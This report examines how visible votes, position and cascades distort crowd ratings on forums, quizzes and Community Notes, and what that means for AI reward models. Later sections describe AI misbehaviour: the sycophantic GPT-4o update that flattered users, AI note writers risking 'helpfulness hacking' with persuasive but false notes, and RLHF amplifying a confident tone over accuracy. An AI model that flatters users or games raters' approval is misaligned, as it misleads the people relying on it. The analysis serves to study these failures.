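Stoddard also found a natural experiment on Hacker News, a site where people share and vote on links about programming and technology. He compared articles that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the site's main ranking, which showed 30 links per page, within half an hour of submission. Which page an article started on depended on how many other articles happened to be doing well at the time. The median final score was 35 for articles that started on the first page, 5 for those on the second and 4 for those on the third.

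In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a post's position from that of its visible score. They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and asked them to choose up to three they wanted to read more about. Different people saw the same ten posts in different positions, and only about half saw the numbers of upvotes and comments. Moving a post from the top to one of the last five places reduced the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%. Showing or hiding the numbers made no detectable difference, and neither the numbers nor the position affected how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the posts were.

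Visible scores may still matter in other settings. All the posts came from a list of already popular posts, so nobody had to choose between a score of 4,000 and a score of 2. People were also choosing what to read, not voting. But position clearly affected them without their noticing, since only 27 of the 585 mentioned it as a reason for their choices. *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?* (Priestley and Mesoudi, 2015) asked 489 Reddit users what influenced their votes, and Glenski and Weninger report that these users gave social influence little weight. Surveys like this may miss influences that people don't notice.

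Early comments have a similar advantage. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) studied Reddit discussions about mental health and simulated what would happen if voters arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments did better in the simulation only because they were available for longer, but their advantage on the real site was greater. The additional votes could come from better positions, visible scores or both.

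### How well popularity follows quality

A ranking can be mostly right even if position and luck decide how individual items fare. Stoddard tried to measure this for Hacker News and five large subreddits. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of people without scores or comment counts. This also measures what the crowd would say independently.

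He recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 and fitted a statistical model to them. The expected number of votes on article i in one ten-minute period was

exp(qᵢ + p + a × age + s × log(score)),

where qᵢ is the article's quality and p is the effect of its position at the time. The numbers a and s measure how votes change with the article's age and its visible score. If an article gets 20 votes in tenth place, where most articles get 10, the model gives it a high quality. If it gets 20 votes in first place, where most get 40, the model gives it a low one. Stoddard tested the method on the music experiment, where the independent visitors provide the right answer, and it recovered the songs' relative quality well.

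Stoddard found a correlation between articles' final scores and their estimated quality of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in the subreddits, compared with 0.57 in the music experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked articles exactly by estimated quality, and 0 would mean no relationship. Few mediocre articles became hits, and few of the best ended with low scores.

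These figures may be too favourable for two reasons. First, the model can estimate quality only for articles that received some attention, and of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The figures therefore leave out good articles that nobody noticed, and overlooking those is probably the worst mistake such a site makes. Second, the quality estimates come from the same votes as the scores. If early luck attracted additional votes in ways that the model doesn't capture, those votes would inflate the quality estimates.

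Adding the visible score to Stoddard's model, which already included quality, position and age, raised the share of the variation in votes it could predict by one to seven percentage points. This small gain is only a rough guide to the score's influence, because score and position are closely linked on these sites and a statistical model can't separate them cleanly. In two of the subreddits, including the score led to the absurd estimate that positions 200 to 300 received more views than the top 50, so Stoddard left it out. The relative influence of score and position probably also differs between communities. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimates position bias and herding separately for each of 120 communities on StackExchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

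### Cascade, conformity or attention

None of these experiments appears to show a strict cascade. A false upvote made the next reader about a third more likely to upvote, whereas in a strict cascade every later voter would have upvoted. Readers reversed false downvotes instead of adding to them, and visitors to the music site ignored the download counts once they had heard a song. Strict cascades in the votes themselves probably cause only a small part of the distortion on real sites.

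On sites that order items by score, attention is probably the largest cause of the change in votes. The gap between the first and second pages of Hacker News is far bigger than any effect Muchnik and colleagues found when position stayed the same. But their experiment shows that a visible score also changes opinions, and a 25% increase from a single vote is not trivial. Nobody has measured how much of this comes from treating votes as evidence and how much from conformity. Separating the two would require an experiment on a live site in which the researchers also knew each voter's private signal.

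The cascade model may describe how people choose what to read better than how they vote. Before opening an article, a reader has only the title to go on, which is a weak private signal that a low score can easily outweigh. If most readers skip the article for this reason, they never form an opinion of it and the next reader sees the same low score, so a good article can fail without anyone voting against it. Visitors to the music site behaved somewhat like these readers when they used download counts to decide what to listen to.

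Anyone who wants to correct the tally needs to know which of these causes made it wrong, because the cause determines what information the votes still contain. Suppose 1,000 people see one comment and 60 upvote it, while 100 people see another and 12 upvote it. If the first comment leads because of position bias, each vote still reflects an honest opinion, and dividing by the number of viewers shows that people liked the second comment twice as often. If most of the 60 were copying earlier votes, the division gives a misleading answer, because those votes don't record the voters' own opinions.

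Hiding the scores would probably have prevented most of the herding that Muchnik and colleagues observed, because their site did not sort comments by popularity. On Hacker News, articles on the first page would keep their advantage even if the site hid the scores, as long as it still used them to choose which articles appeared there.

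## When the crowd's verdict departs from an expert's

The experiments on live sites and with songs compared a crowd's visible votes with what the same crowd would have said independently. A designer who wants an overseer's judgement also needs an expert's verdict on the same items. That verdict shows how far the crowd would differ from the expert when voting independently, and whether showing the votes widens the gap.

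### Two simulated courses

Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, collected all three verdicts. They built two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of painting. The students were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Ten workers per course answered questions and explained their answers, producing 50 explanations in programming and 100 in art. Other workers, in groups of 25, then upvoted the explanations they thought were good. Three groups in each course saw how many upvotes each explanation had so far, with the most popular listed first. A fourth group saw no votes and read the explanations in random order.

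The researchers also graded the explanations themselves and treated the two with the best grades as the experts' picks. In each condition, about 100 new workers studied two explanations and then took a test. The two explanations were either the top two from one of the votes, the experts' picks, or a random pair. To check the researchers' grading, two computer science professors and one art professor graded the explanations in their own field for usefulness to other students. Each had taught introductory courses for more than 15 years.

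The professors graded the experts' picks higher than those chosen by visible voting. The p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance alone, was 0.0001 in art and 0.01 in programming. Hidden voting did slightly but not significantly better than visible voting in both courses, and it still fell short of the experts.

People in the art course seem to have copied one another, because upvotes were much more concentrated on a few explanations when voters could see other people's upvotes. The difference was not significant in the programming course. Most of the programming explanations were poor, with an average grade of 2.4 out of 10 compared with 6.1 in art, so voters tended to find the same few good ones whether or not they could see other people's votes.

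However, when learners rated their own skill from 0 to 4 before and after the course, they reported the largest gains with the picks from visible voting. The advantage was clear over hidden voting (p = 0.0005) and random picks (p = 0.002), and marginal over the experts' picks (p = 0.04). Average test scores followed the same pattern, but most of the differences were not significant. The main exception was art, where learners scored higher with the picks from visible voting than with the experts' picks (p = 0.03).

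Showing the votes only slightly reduced agreement with the professors, even in the course where people copied, which is mildly reassuring about herding for a designer who wanted the professors' opinion. But the professors' grades did not predict which explanations learners would find most helpful, so a designer who wanted students to learn has reason to doubt the professors as overseers. Celis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done worse because they graded each explanation separately. The two best explanations might make the same point, whereas voters who see the current leaders can favour one that adds something. The voters were also beginners, and may have known better than a professor what confuses a beginner.

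Neither conclusion is secure. Each course had only one hidden vote, and everyone in that condition studied the explanations that won it. The p-value of 0.0005 is good evidence that learners were less satisfied with those explanations, but another group of 25 hidden voters might have chosen better ones. The self-reports are also a weak guide to learning, since reported skill after the course had a correlation of only 0.31 with test scores. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, the advantage over the experts' picks is no longer significant, though the advantage over hidden voting still is. In some comparisons even the random explanations did better on average than the experts', which suggests that the outcome measures were barely sensitive to the quality of the explanations. Visible voting also sorted the list, so the experiment can't separate copying from position bias.

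### Questions with a right answer

A quiz allows a cleaner comparison, with the answer key in the overseer's place. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021), people in a laboratory answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as art, history and geometry. They voted one at a time, in groups of 10 to 14. Only some groups could see how many votes each option had already received. The table adds up the results of the eight sessions reported in the paper's appendix.

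| Questions | Majority verdicts in each condition | Correct with votes hidden | Correct with votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right on their own (25) | 200 | 179 | 160 |
| Most people wrong on their own (5) | 40 | 14 | 23 |
| All 30 | 240 | 193 | 183 |

Showing the votes raised the majority's error rate from 20% to 24%. The groups got 19 fewer verdicts right on the easier questions but 9 more right on the harder ones, so showing the votes changed at least 28 of the 240 verdicts, or 12%. The error rate rose by less than this because the gains partly offset the losses.

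The laboratory gain on hard questions could be due to chance, but it appeared again online in groups of 100, where majorities got 9% of the hard questions right with votes hidden and 30% with votes visible. When people vote independently, a large crowd almost always gets a question wrong if most of its members would. When they vote in turn and can see earlier votes, the first few voters occasionally know the answer and the rest follow them. Chance in the early votes can therefore lead a crowd to the right answer when most members would have been wrong, but it more often does harm, because the majority would have got most questions right. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, the online groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but not on difficult ones, even after 100 votes.

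Visible votes made individual answers more accurate but majorities less accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose 65% of people in each of ten groups would answer correctly on their own, so all ten majorities would be right. When votes are visible, eight groups have early votes that are mostly right and reach 90% correct, while two have early votes that are mostly wrong and fall to 20%. The share of correct answers rises from 65% to 76%, but two majorities are now wrong. A study that measures only individual accuracy can therefore miss a decline in the accuracy of majorities.

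Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023), in *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, found that seeing earlier ratings can make people's own ratings more or less accurate, depending on who rates first. They asked 4,000 people, half liberal and half conservative, to judge whether 20 politically charged statements were true. The true statements summarised published scientific findings and the false ones reversed them. When liberals and conservatives took turns, showing the earlier ratings raised the share of correct answers from 64.0% to 68.5%. When everyone who was politically sympathetic to a false statement rated it first, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for liberal-leaning statements and five for conservative-leaning ones.

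In the cascade model, voters arrive in an order unrelated to their opinions. But on a social network, a post usually reaches its author's sympathisers first, so the few early votes may also be biased. Having sympathisers vote first raised accuracy by six to nine points when the statement was true. Their votes therefore make a message look accurate whether or not it is.

Copying is also more likely to put the wrong option on top when the options are close in quality. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. People chose the answer listed first 52% of the time, and 59% of the time when it was labelled the most popular.

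In a simplified version of their model, 18% of people always choose the top answer and the rest judge for themselves, so the top answer gets 59% of choices on average. If the worse answer is on top, the better one can overtake it only by winning more than half of all choices, which requires about 61% of the people who judge for themselves to prefer it (0.82 × 0.61 = 0.5). Popularity ranking will therefore correct a clear mistake, but it can leave the worse of two similar answers on top indefinitely. This often matters little, because the two answers are almost equally good.

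A crowd can be nearly unanimous and still far from the truth, and showing people the votes may then make it more unanimous. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that in choices between two options, social influence is most likely to enlarge the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Morton and colleagues saw the same effect on the misleading questions in their quiz.

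### Users and moderators

Slashdot users called 92% of one another's moderations fair, a figure that reflects the approval of other users rather than an overseer. They saw each decision and the moderator's stated reason before judging it, which may have encouraged them to agree. They approved a smaller share of downward moderations (77%) than upward ones (94%).

There is also little sign of cascades in the site's logs. Lampe and Resnick found that only 28% of comments received any moderation, and almost half of those received just one, so there was often no earlier moderation to copy. Moderators reversed 25% of unfair downward moderations on comments with a score of −1, which few people would see, compared with 57% on comments with a score of 4. Only 7% of the last fifth of comments in each discussion received any moderation, compared with 59% of the first fifth. Inattention explains this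 pattern well, though copying may have contributed.

Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) compared users with actual moderators in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, a survey of 798 users of a Reddit community where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Each user saw five comments that had been reported for breaking a rule, then said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators had done. Because users answered in a private survey rather than by upvoting, they could not copy one another, so any gap between their answers and the moderators' decisions is standing disagreement.

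The users liked the rules, rating four of the five above 4 out of 5 on average, but they disagreed with the moderators about how to apply them. The correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 across the rules. It was lowest for the rule that a direct reply must challenge the original poster's view. Moderators removed 80% of the comments reported under that rule, while users expected them to remove 39%, so at least 41% of the users' predictions must have been wrong. Overall, users' predictions matched the moderators' decisions little better than the users' own opinions did.

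A site can correct for users who are merely more lenient than moderators by removing a comment when a smaller share of users objects. The low correlations are a bigger problem because they mean users and moderators often objected to different comments. They also point to a possible weakness in Buterin's scheme, in which people bet on what moderators will decide. Bettors would have money at stake and, unlike these users, could learn from the results, but they might start out knowing very little about how the moderators judge.

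The moderators were not entirely consistent either. Four of them reviewed 134 old comments, most of which they had not handled before, and disagreed with the original decisions 26% of the time. Users who judged the same comments disagreed 30% of the time, so on this small sample a second moderator matched the original decision only slightly more often than an ordinary user did. Part of the apparent persistent disagreement between users and moderators is therefore inconsistency among the moderators. Using a panel's considered judgement as the standard could reduce that inconsistency.

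Reported comments are also harder to judge than most, because at least one person thought each comment was worth posting and another thought it broke a rule. Barnoy's news-site survey also used only contentious comments. Agreement on ordinary comments is probably higher.

### Crowds and fact-checkers

The crowd does much better at checking news. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles and rated their accuracy, taking about 36 seconds per article.

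The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. For groups of 22 laypeople, balanced between the political parties and told who had published the article, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average was 0.66. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating. If the fact-checkers' ratings varied by similar amounts, the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker would be about 0.57. The crowd therefore predicted one fact-checker's ratings nearly as well as another fact-checker would have. Ratings from ten laypeople cost about 90 cents per article.

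Given a true article and one that was false, misleading or unclear, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time, and larger crowds did hardly any better. That figure was at least 90% where the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 78% where they disagreed. Using only people with above-average political knowledge roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, but didn't significantly improve the results of a crowd of 26. Some of the gap between the crowd and the fact-checkers may also arise because the fact-checkers could research an article for up to half an hour.

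Finer rating scales can delay a cascade, but they seem to do little to reduce lasting disagreement between a crowd and an expert. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd ratings of politicians' statements with professional fact-checkers' verdicts, using scales of 3, 6 and 100 levels. Agreement was similar on all three scales, except that the 100-level scale gave a different result for one of the two sets of statements.

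A crowd's performance depends on the claim and on the expert it is compared with. *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that complex and specialised claims can significantly affect a crowd's accuracy. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of scientists. A site's overseer may also not want to follow professional fact-checkers. For *Wisdom of Two Crowds* (2023), Bozarth, Im and colleagues interviewed 18 Reddit moderators about COVID-19 misinformation. A quarter of them distrusted professional fact-checkers, so even a crowd that matched the fact-checkers perfectly could be a poor proxy for those moderators.

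### Votes on programming answers

*Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) estimated Stack Overflow users' skills from their activity on the site. An answer by someone with 10% more skill in the relevant area received only 0.14% more votes and was 0.1 percentage points more likely to be the top-voted answer. Voters may not recognise expertise, or they may be following earlier votes, and these explanations are hard to tell apart on question-and-answer sites. The skill estimate also can't replace an expert's opinion of each answer.

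Stack Overflow lets the person who asked a question mark one answer as accepted. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a finding by Gantayat and colleagues that voters then favoured the accepted answer over alternatives that previously had similar or higher scores. It also cites a finding by Meng and colleagues that acceptance marks, scores and users' reputations had misled people into accepting insecure code, which a security expert would have rejected. The first voters may have missed the flaw themselves, or later voters may have been less likely to notice it because the answer already looked trustworthy, and hiding the votes would help only in the second case.

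### Which gap is larger

The two quizzes offer the most direct comparison of standing disagreement with aggregation loss, if the answer key stands in for the overseer. In Frey and van de Rijt's laboratory, independent majorities were wrong 20% of the time, and making votes visible raised that by a net four percentage points. In Morton and colleagues' quiz, groups that saw no votes were wrong 37% of the time, and seeing votes added three points. In both, standing disagreement was several times larger than the net aggregation loss, although small groups also make some mistakes by chance.

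These totals depend heavily on the mix of questions. On the 25 questions that most of Frey and van de Rijt's participants could answer, showing the votes nearly doubled the error rate, from 10.5% to 20%. On these questions, aggregation loss caused about as much error as all other sources combined. On the five questions that most people got wrong, independent majorities were wrong 65% of the time, and copying reduced the errors.

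No similar experiment exists for a live site, but we can roughly estimate how well a sequential tally correlates with the overseer's judgement. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, we can multiply the sequential tally's correlation with an independent tally by the independent crowd's correlation with the overseer. Stoddard found correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 between articles' final scores and their estimated quality in the eyes of the crowd, so 0.7 is a reasonable middle value for the first link. For the second, 0.3 is typical of the ChangeMyView moderators and 0.66 of the fact-checkers.

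| Overseer | Correlation with the tally as it stands | If aggregation loss disappeared | If standing disagreement disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community moderators | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Standing disagreement is a much bigger problem than the other gap for a site that wants to reproduce its moderators' decisions. The two gaps matter about equally when the overseers are fact-checkers.

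The figures come from different sites and different kinds of judgement, so they give only an order of magnitude. Stoddard's correlations are probably too high, which makes aggregation loss look too small, and part of that loss is position bias. The moderators' correlation covers only disputed comments and is affected by the moderators' own inconsistency, so it probably makes standing disagreement look too large. A proper measurement would take a random sample of comments and compare the ordinary votes with private ratings from users and with the considered verdict of a panel of moderators. In 2004, Lampe and Resnick proposed collecting such private user ratings on Slashdot as a next step.

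## What this means for AI training and evaluation

AI developers use people's ratings both to train models and to compare finished ones. Information cascades threaten only some of these ratings, because raters can copy one another only if they learn what others decided.

| Type of rating | What the rater knows of other verdicts | Can raters copy one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes collected from a forum | The running score and the order it produces | Yes |
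| Comparisons by annotators who work separately | Nothing | No |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot | Nothing | No |
| Blind votes between two unnamed models | Nothing about that pair of answers | No |
| Ratings of fact-checking notes on X | Little at first, then the note's public status | Mainly after the status appears |
| Verdicts of AI judges | Whatever the developer puts in the prompt | If the prompt includes earlier verdicts |
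| Labels from people who consult one AI assistant | The assistant's opinion | No, but they can all copy the assistant |

### Votes collected from forums

Forum votes are plentiful and cost little to collect. In 2021 Anthropic trained its preference models (its name for reward models) first on forum votes, then on comparisons people had made specifically for training. It did not publish its Reddit votes, but Stanford researchers later released a dataset of the same kind.

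The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset contains about 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each comparison has a question, two replies, and a label for the reply that Reddit users collectively preferred. Raw scores would be a poor guide to this preference because earlier replies have longer to collect votes. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later reply has the higher score. For example, if a reply posted at nine o'clock ends with a score of 20 and one posted at ten ends with 35, a head start can't explain the second reply's lead. If the scores were reversed, a head start could explain the difference, so the dataset would exclude the pair.

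This rule accounts for the earlier reply's head start but not for voters copying one another. Suppose readers who couldn't see any scores would have given the earlier reply 20 points and the later one 17. If a stray early upvote raised the later reply's score by 25%, the average effect that Muchnik and colleagues found, it would reach about 21, and the dataset would record the weaker reply as preferred. The dataset's documentation says that Reddit's public scores influence voters, so the labels may differ from what users would choose by voting independently.

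A comment's position on the page can also distort its rating. Reddit lists well-rated comments first and collapses those at the bottom, and rayhou (2023) asked the Stanford team about this in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* A member of the team replied that a later comment must have overcome these advantages at some point, even if it benefited from them afterwards. That is true, but a few lucky early votes might be enough to overcome them. The team member acknowledged that earlier voters count for more, because they decide which comment gets the advantage.

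The team recommends training on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other. On the cooking data, this improved predictions even for pairs with narrower gaps. A twofold gap is also larger than the average effect of one stray vote. It protects less against the effect of position, which was much larger than twofold on Hacker News.

The team thinks these biases matter little in practice, because models learn to predict the dataset's labels about as accurately as they predict labels from individual annotators. The best models get 72–73% of unseen pairs right. But the test labels come from the same kind of voting as the training labels, so a model that had learned what attracts copied votes would also score well on them.

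The accuracy figure is evidence against the most extreme possibility, that the scores are entirely the result of copying. The dataset includes only replies with a score of at least 2, which on Reddit means at least one more upvote than downvotes. In Johnicholas's forum example, a lead of one vote is enough to start endless approval. If Reddit worked the same way, every reply in the dataset would be in an approving cascade, and its score would reflect only how many people had seen it. A model given only the text would then be unlikely to do much better than guessing. The labels therefore probably contain real information about what readers liked, mixed with an unknown amount of copying.

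### Ratings that people give in private

Annotators who work separately can't copy one another's ratings, and neither can chatbot users whose thumbs-up ratings only the company sees. The same is true of voters on Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and combines the votes into a public ranking. The ranking might influence a voter who recognises a model's style, but that voter still can't see how others judged the same two answers.

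People who rate AI responses privately may not hold their opinions firmly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, though they may sometimes have sensed that something was wrong without saying so. Still, raters who miss so many swaps would probably be easy to sway if they could see other people's ratings.

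Hiding earlier votes from raters prevents aggregation loss but does not resolve a standing disagreement between the crowd and the overseer. The clearest example of such a disagreement is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

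OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Before the release, it tested the new model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, whose job was to judge the model against a written description of how it should behave, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

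If the expert testers stand in for the overseer, the whole error was standing disagreement between them and the users. A larger trial would have measured the users' approval more precisely and made the release look even safer. Users might also have disagreed with their own ratings on reflection. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may regret a month later that they followed its advice. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

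The episode doesn't show how much damage the thumbs signal did by itself, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

Thumbs ratings and Arena votes may also be especially likely to reward sycophancy, because the person who asked the question judges the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture but have not tested that such ratings reward agreement more than a separate annotator's ratings would. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training with a reward model.) Someone who writes a question that is based on a misconception is bound to share it, while a separate annotator might not.

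### What Community Notes raters see

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), lies between public and private voting. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Only these contributors can see a note that still needs ratings (Mohammadi et al., 2026). X displays it to everyone once raters with different viewpoints have found it helpful. According to the 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, X publishes individual ratings only after 48 hours, so the first raters have little to copy.

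They do have a reason to predict the outcome, because X gives each rater a score of

(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of ratings they made before a note's status was known, and s is the number of these that matched the final status. The penalty h counts notes they rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly considered abusive. X ignores the ratings of anyone with a score below 0.66 in its second round of calculation. A rater who matched the final status 60 times out of 100 would therefore lose influence, even if the other 40 notes contained errors that most people had missed. Buterin's scheme rewards people for predicting a moderator, but this one rewards them for predicting the crowd.

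Excluding ratings made after a note's status was known removes the easiest way for raters to earn a good score, which is to agree with a verdict X has already announced. Early ratings can still affect how many people see a note, because the Community Notes documentation lists a good reception from initial raters among the criteria for showing it to more raters. A note that happens to get poor early ratings may therefore never reach the people who would have liked it.

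X also doesn't simply add up the ratings. Its algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ,

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful and iᵤ is the user's own generosity. The product fᵤ · fₙ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. Whatever approval remains goes into iₙ, which is the note's helpfulness score. If only people on one side of politics copy one another, the algorithm will attribute much of their approval to viewpoint. If people on both sides copy, iₙ rises as it would for a note that both sides honestly liked.

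Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied what happens after X displays a note. Of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, it later withdrew 30.2% as more ratings came in. The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note went on display. The note's surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings then rose among raters whose past ratings resembled the writer's and fell among those who usually disagreed with the writer.

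In a cascade, the note's success should have won over some of its opponents, so this doesn't look like one. Chuai and colleagues think it reflects partisan or coordinated rating, but higher turnout could produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the writer's allies submit nine helpful ratings and one unhelpful one every 15 minutes, while opponents submit one helpful and three unhelpful. If turnout doubles in both groups, the allies' surplus of helpful ratings rises from 8 to 16 and the opponents' falls from −2 to −4.

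### AI systems that write for the raters

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, though people still do the rating. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI notes in the first seven months, or 7.4% of the total. Raters judged 18.0% of them helpful enough to display, compared with 8.9% of human notes. By June 2026 a single system, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, according to its developers' paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

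Past ratings shape the Community Writer's work at almost every step. One model, trained on the outcomes of earlier notes, picks the posts where a note is most likely to succeed. Two versions of the language model Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data, then draft up to three notes each. Another model, trained on ratings, chooses the best. After submission, a further model uses incoming ratings to delete notes that seem unlikely to succeed. The number of notes an AI writer can submit each day also depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, as a share of all its notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

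All this saves the volunteers' time. The Community Writer supplied over half of the displayed notes while using 22% of the ratings. But automatic deletion gives the first raters more power, because later raters can't rescue a deleted note. X's newer Collaborative Notes may also pass on early opinions. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that an AI drafts these notes and revises them in response to ratings and suggestions. Later raters therefore judge a text that earlier ones have already shaped.

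The greater risk is that AI writers will learn to please raters without being accurate. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by members of the Community Notes team, proposes training AI writers directly on ratings. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, and the system would calculate the note's expected helpfulness score from those predictions. The paper warns that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. A better model could also assemble convincing evidence for a false claim, making the error harder for raters to spot.

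Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of the notes it checked on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That study appeared in 2024, before AI systems began writing notes with the raters' approval as their target. The higher approval rate of AI notes can't show whether they are equally accurate, because the systems write them to win that approval.

### When copying harms a reward model

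Copied votes do the least harm to a reward model when their mistakes have nothing to do with what the answers say. Suppose people truly prefer the first of two answers with probability P, and an unrelated error reverses each label with probability ε. The share of labels in favour of the first answer is then

½ + (1 − 2ε)(P − ½).

If 70% of people prefer an answer and errors reverse 30% of the labels, 58% of the labels will still favour it. With enough data, the reward model will still rank the answers correctly, but it needs about six times as many comparisons to reach the same confidence as it would without the errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noisy labels in practice. About a third of its 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones, but the trend it had found without noise still held, with a slightly looser fit.

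Labelling errors can do damage that developers overlook, even when the errors are unrelated to each other. Wu reversed labels at random in a public set of comparisons and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores that the smaller model gave to better and worse answers, and reversing 33% did the same for the larger model. But developers usually check how many pairs a model ranks correctly, and that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels reversed. With half of them reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, although the scores it gave to its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

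The harm also depended on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences did much less harm. This is a concern for forum data because Burghardt and colleagues found that copying is more likely to put the wrong answer on top when two answers are similar in quality. The comparison overstates the danger, though, since Wu reversed all the close pairs and copying would reverse only some.

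When mistakes depend on a feature of the answers, however, more data only teaches the model to value that feature. In Johnicholas's forum, a bad post has a 20% chance of making a favourable impression on each reader. Suppose a confident tone raises this to 30%, but readers don't realise it and interpret one another's votes as before. If q is the chance of a favourable impression, the chance that a bad post ends in endless approval is q / [1 − q(1 − q)]. The table compares this with independent voting.

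| How the forum judges a bad post | Chance of approval, plain tone | Chance of approval, confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in turn until a cascade forms | 24% | 38% |
| One independent vote | 20% | 30% |
| Majority of 25 independent votes | Under 0.1% | 2% |

A majority vote among many independent readers still rejects the confident post almost every time. When readers vote one after another, the group approves it more than a third of the time, because a favourable first reader is enough to start a cascade. Cascades therefore turn a slight bias in first impressions into a substantial bias in final verdicts.

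However, a single independent vote shows a bias nearly as large, and developers often train reward models on one person's label for each comparison. A model trained this way would also learn that a confident tone earns approval. Hiding the votes has its full benefit only if the developer also collects several opinions on each item and combines them.

Training can then make the bias much larger. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLHF that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher for answers that show it than for answers that don't.

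The forum figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose all of a model's possible answers to a question are bad, and 20% of them sound confident. A reward model trained on the cascaded verdicts would learn that confidence roughly doubles the odds of approval. If the reward model expresses rewards as log-odds, training with β = 3 multiplies the odds of a confident answer by about 7.5, and the share of confident answers rises from 20% to 65%. If the reward model were trained on single independent votes instead, the share would rise to 56%. On questions where the model can produce a good answer, the reward for quality would easily outweigh the reward for tone.

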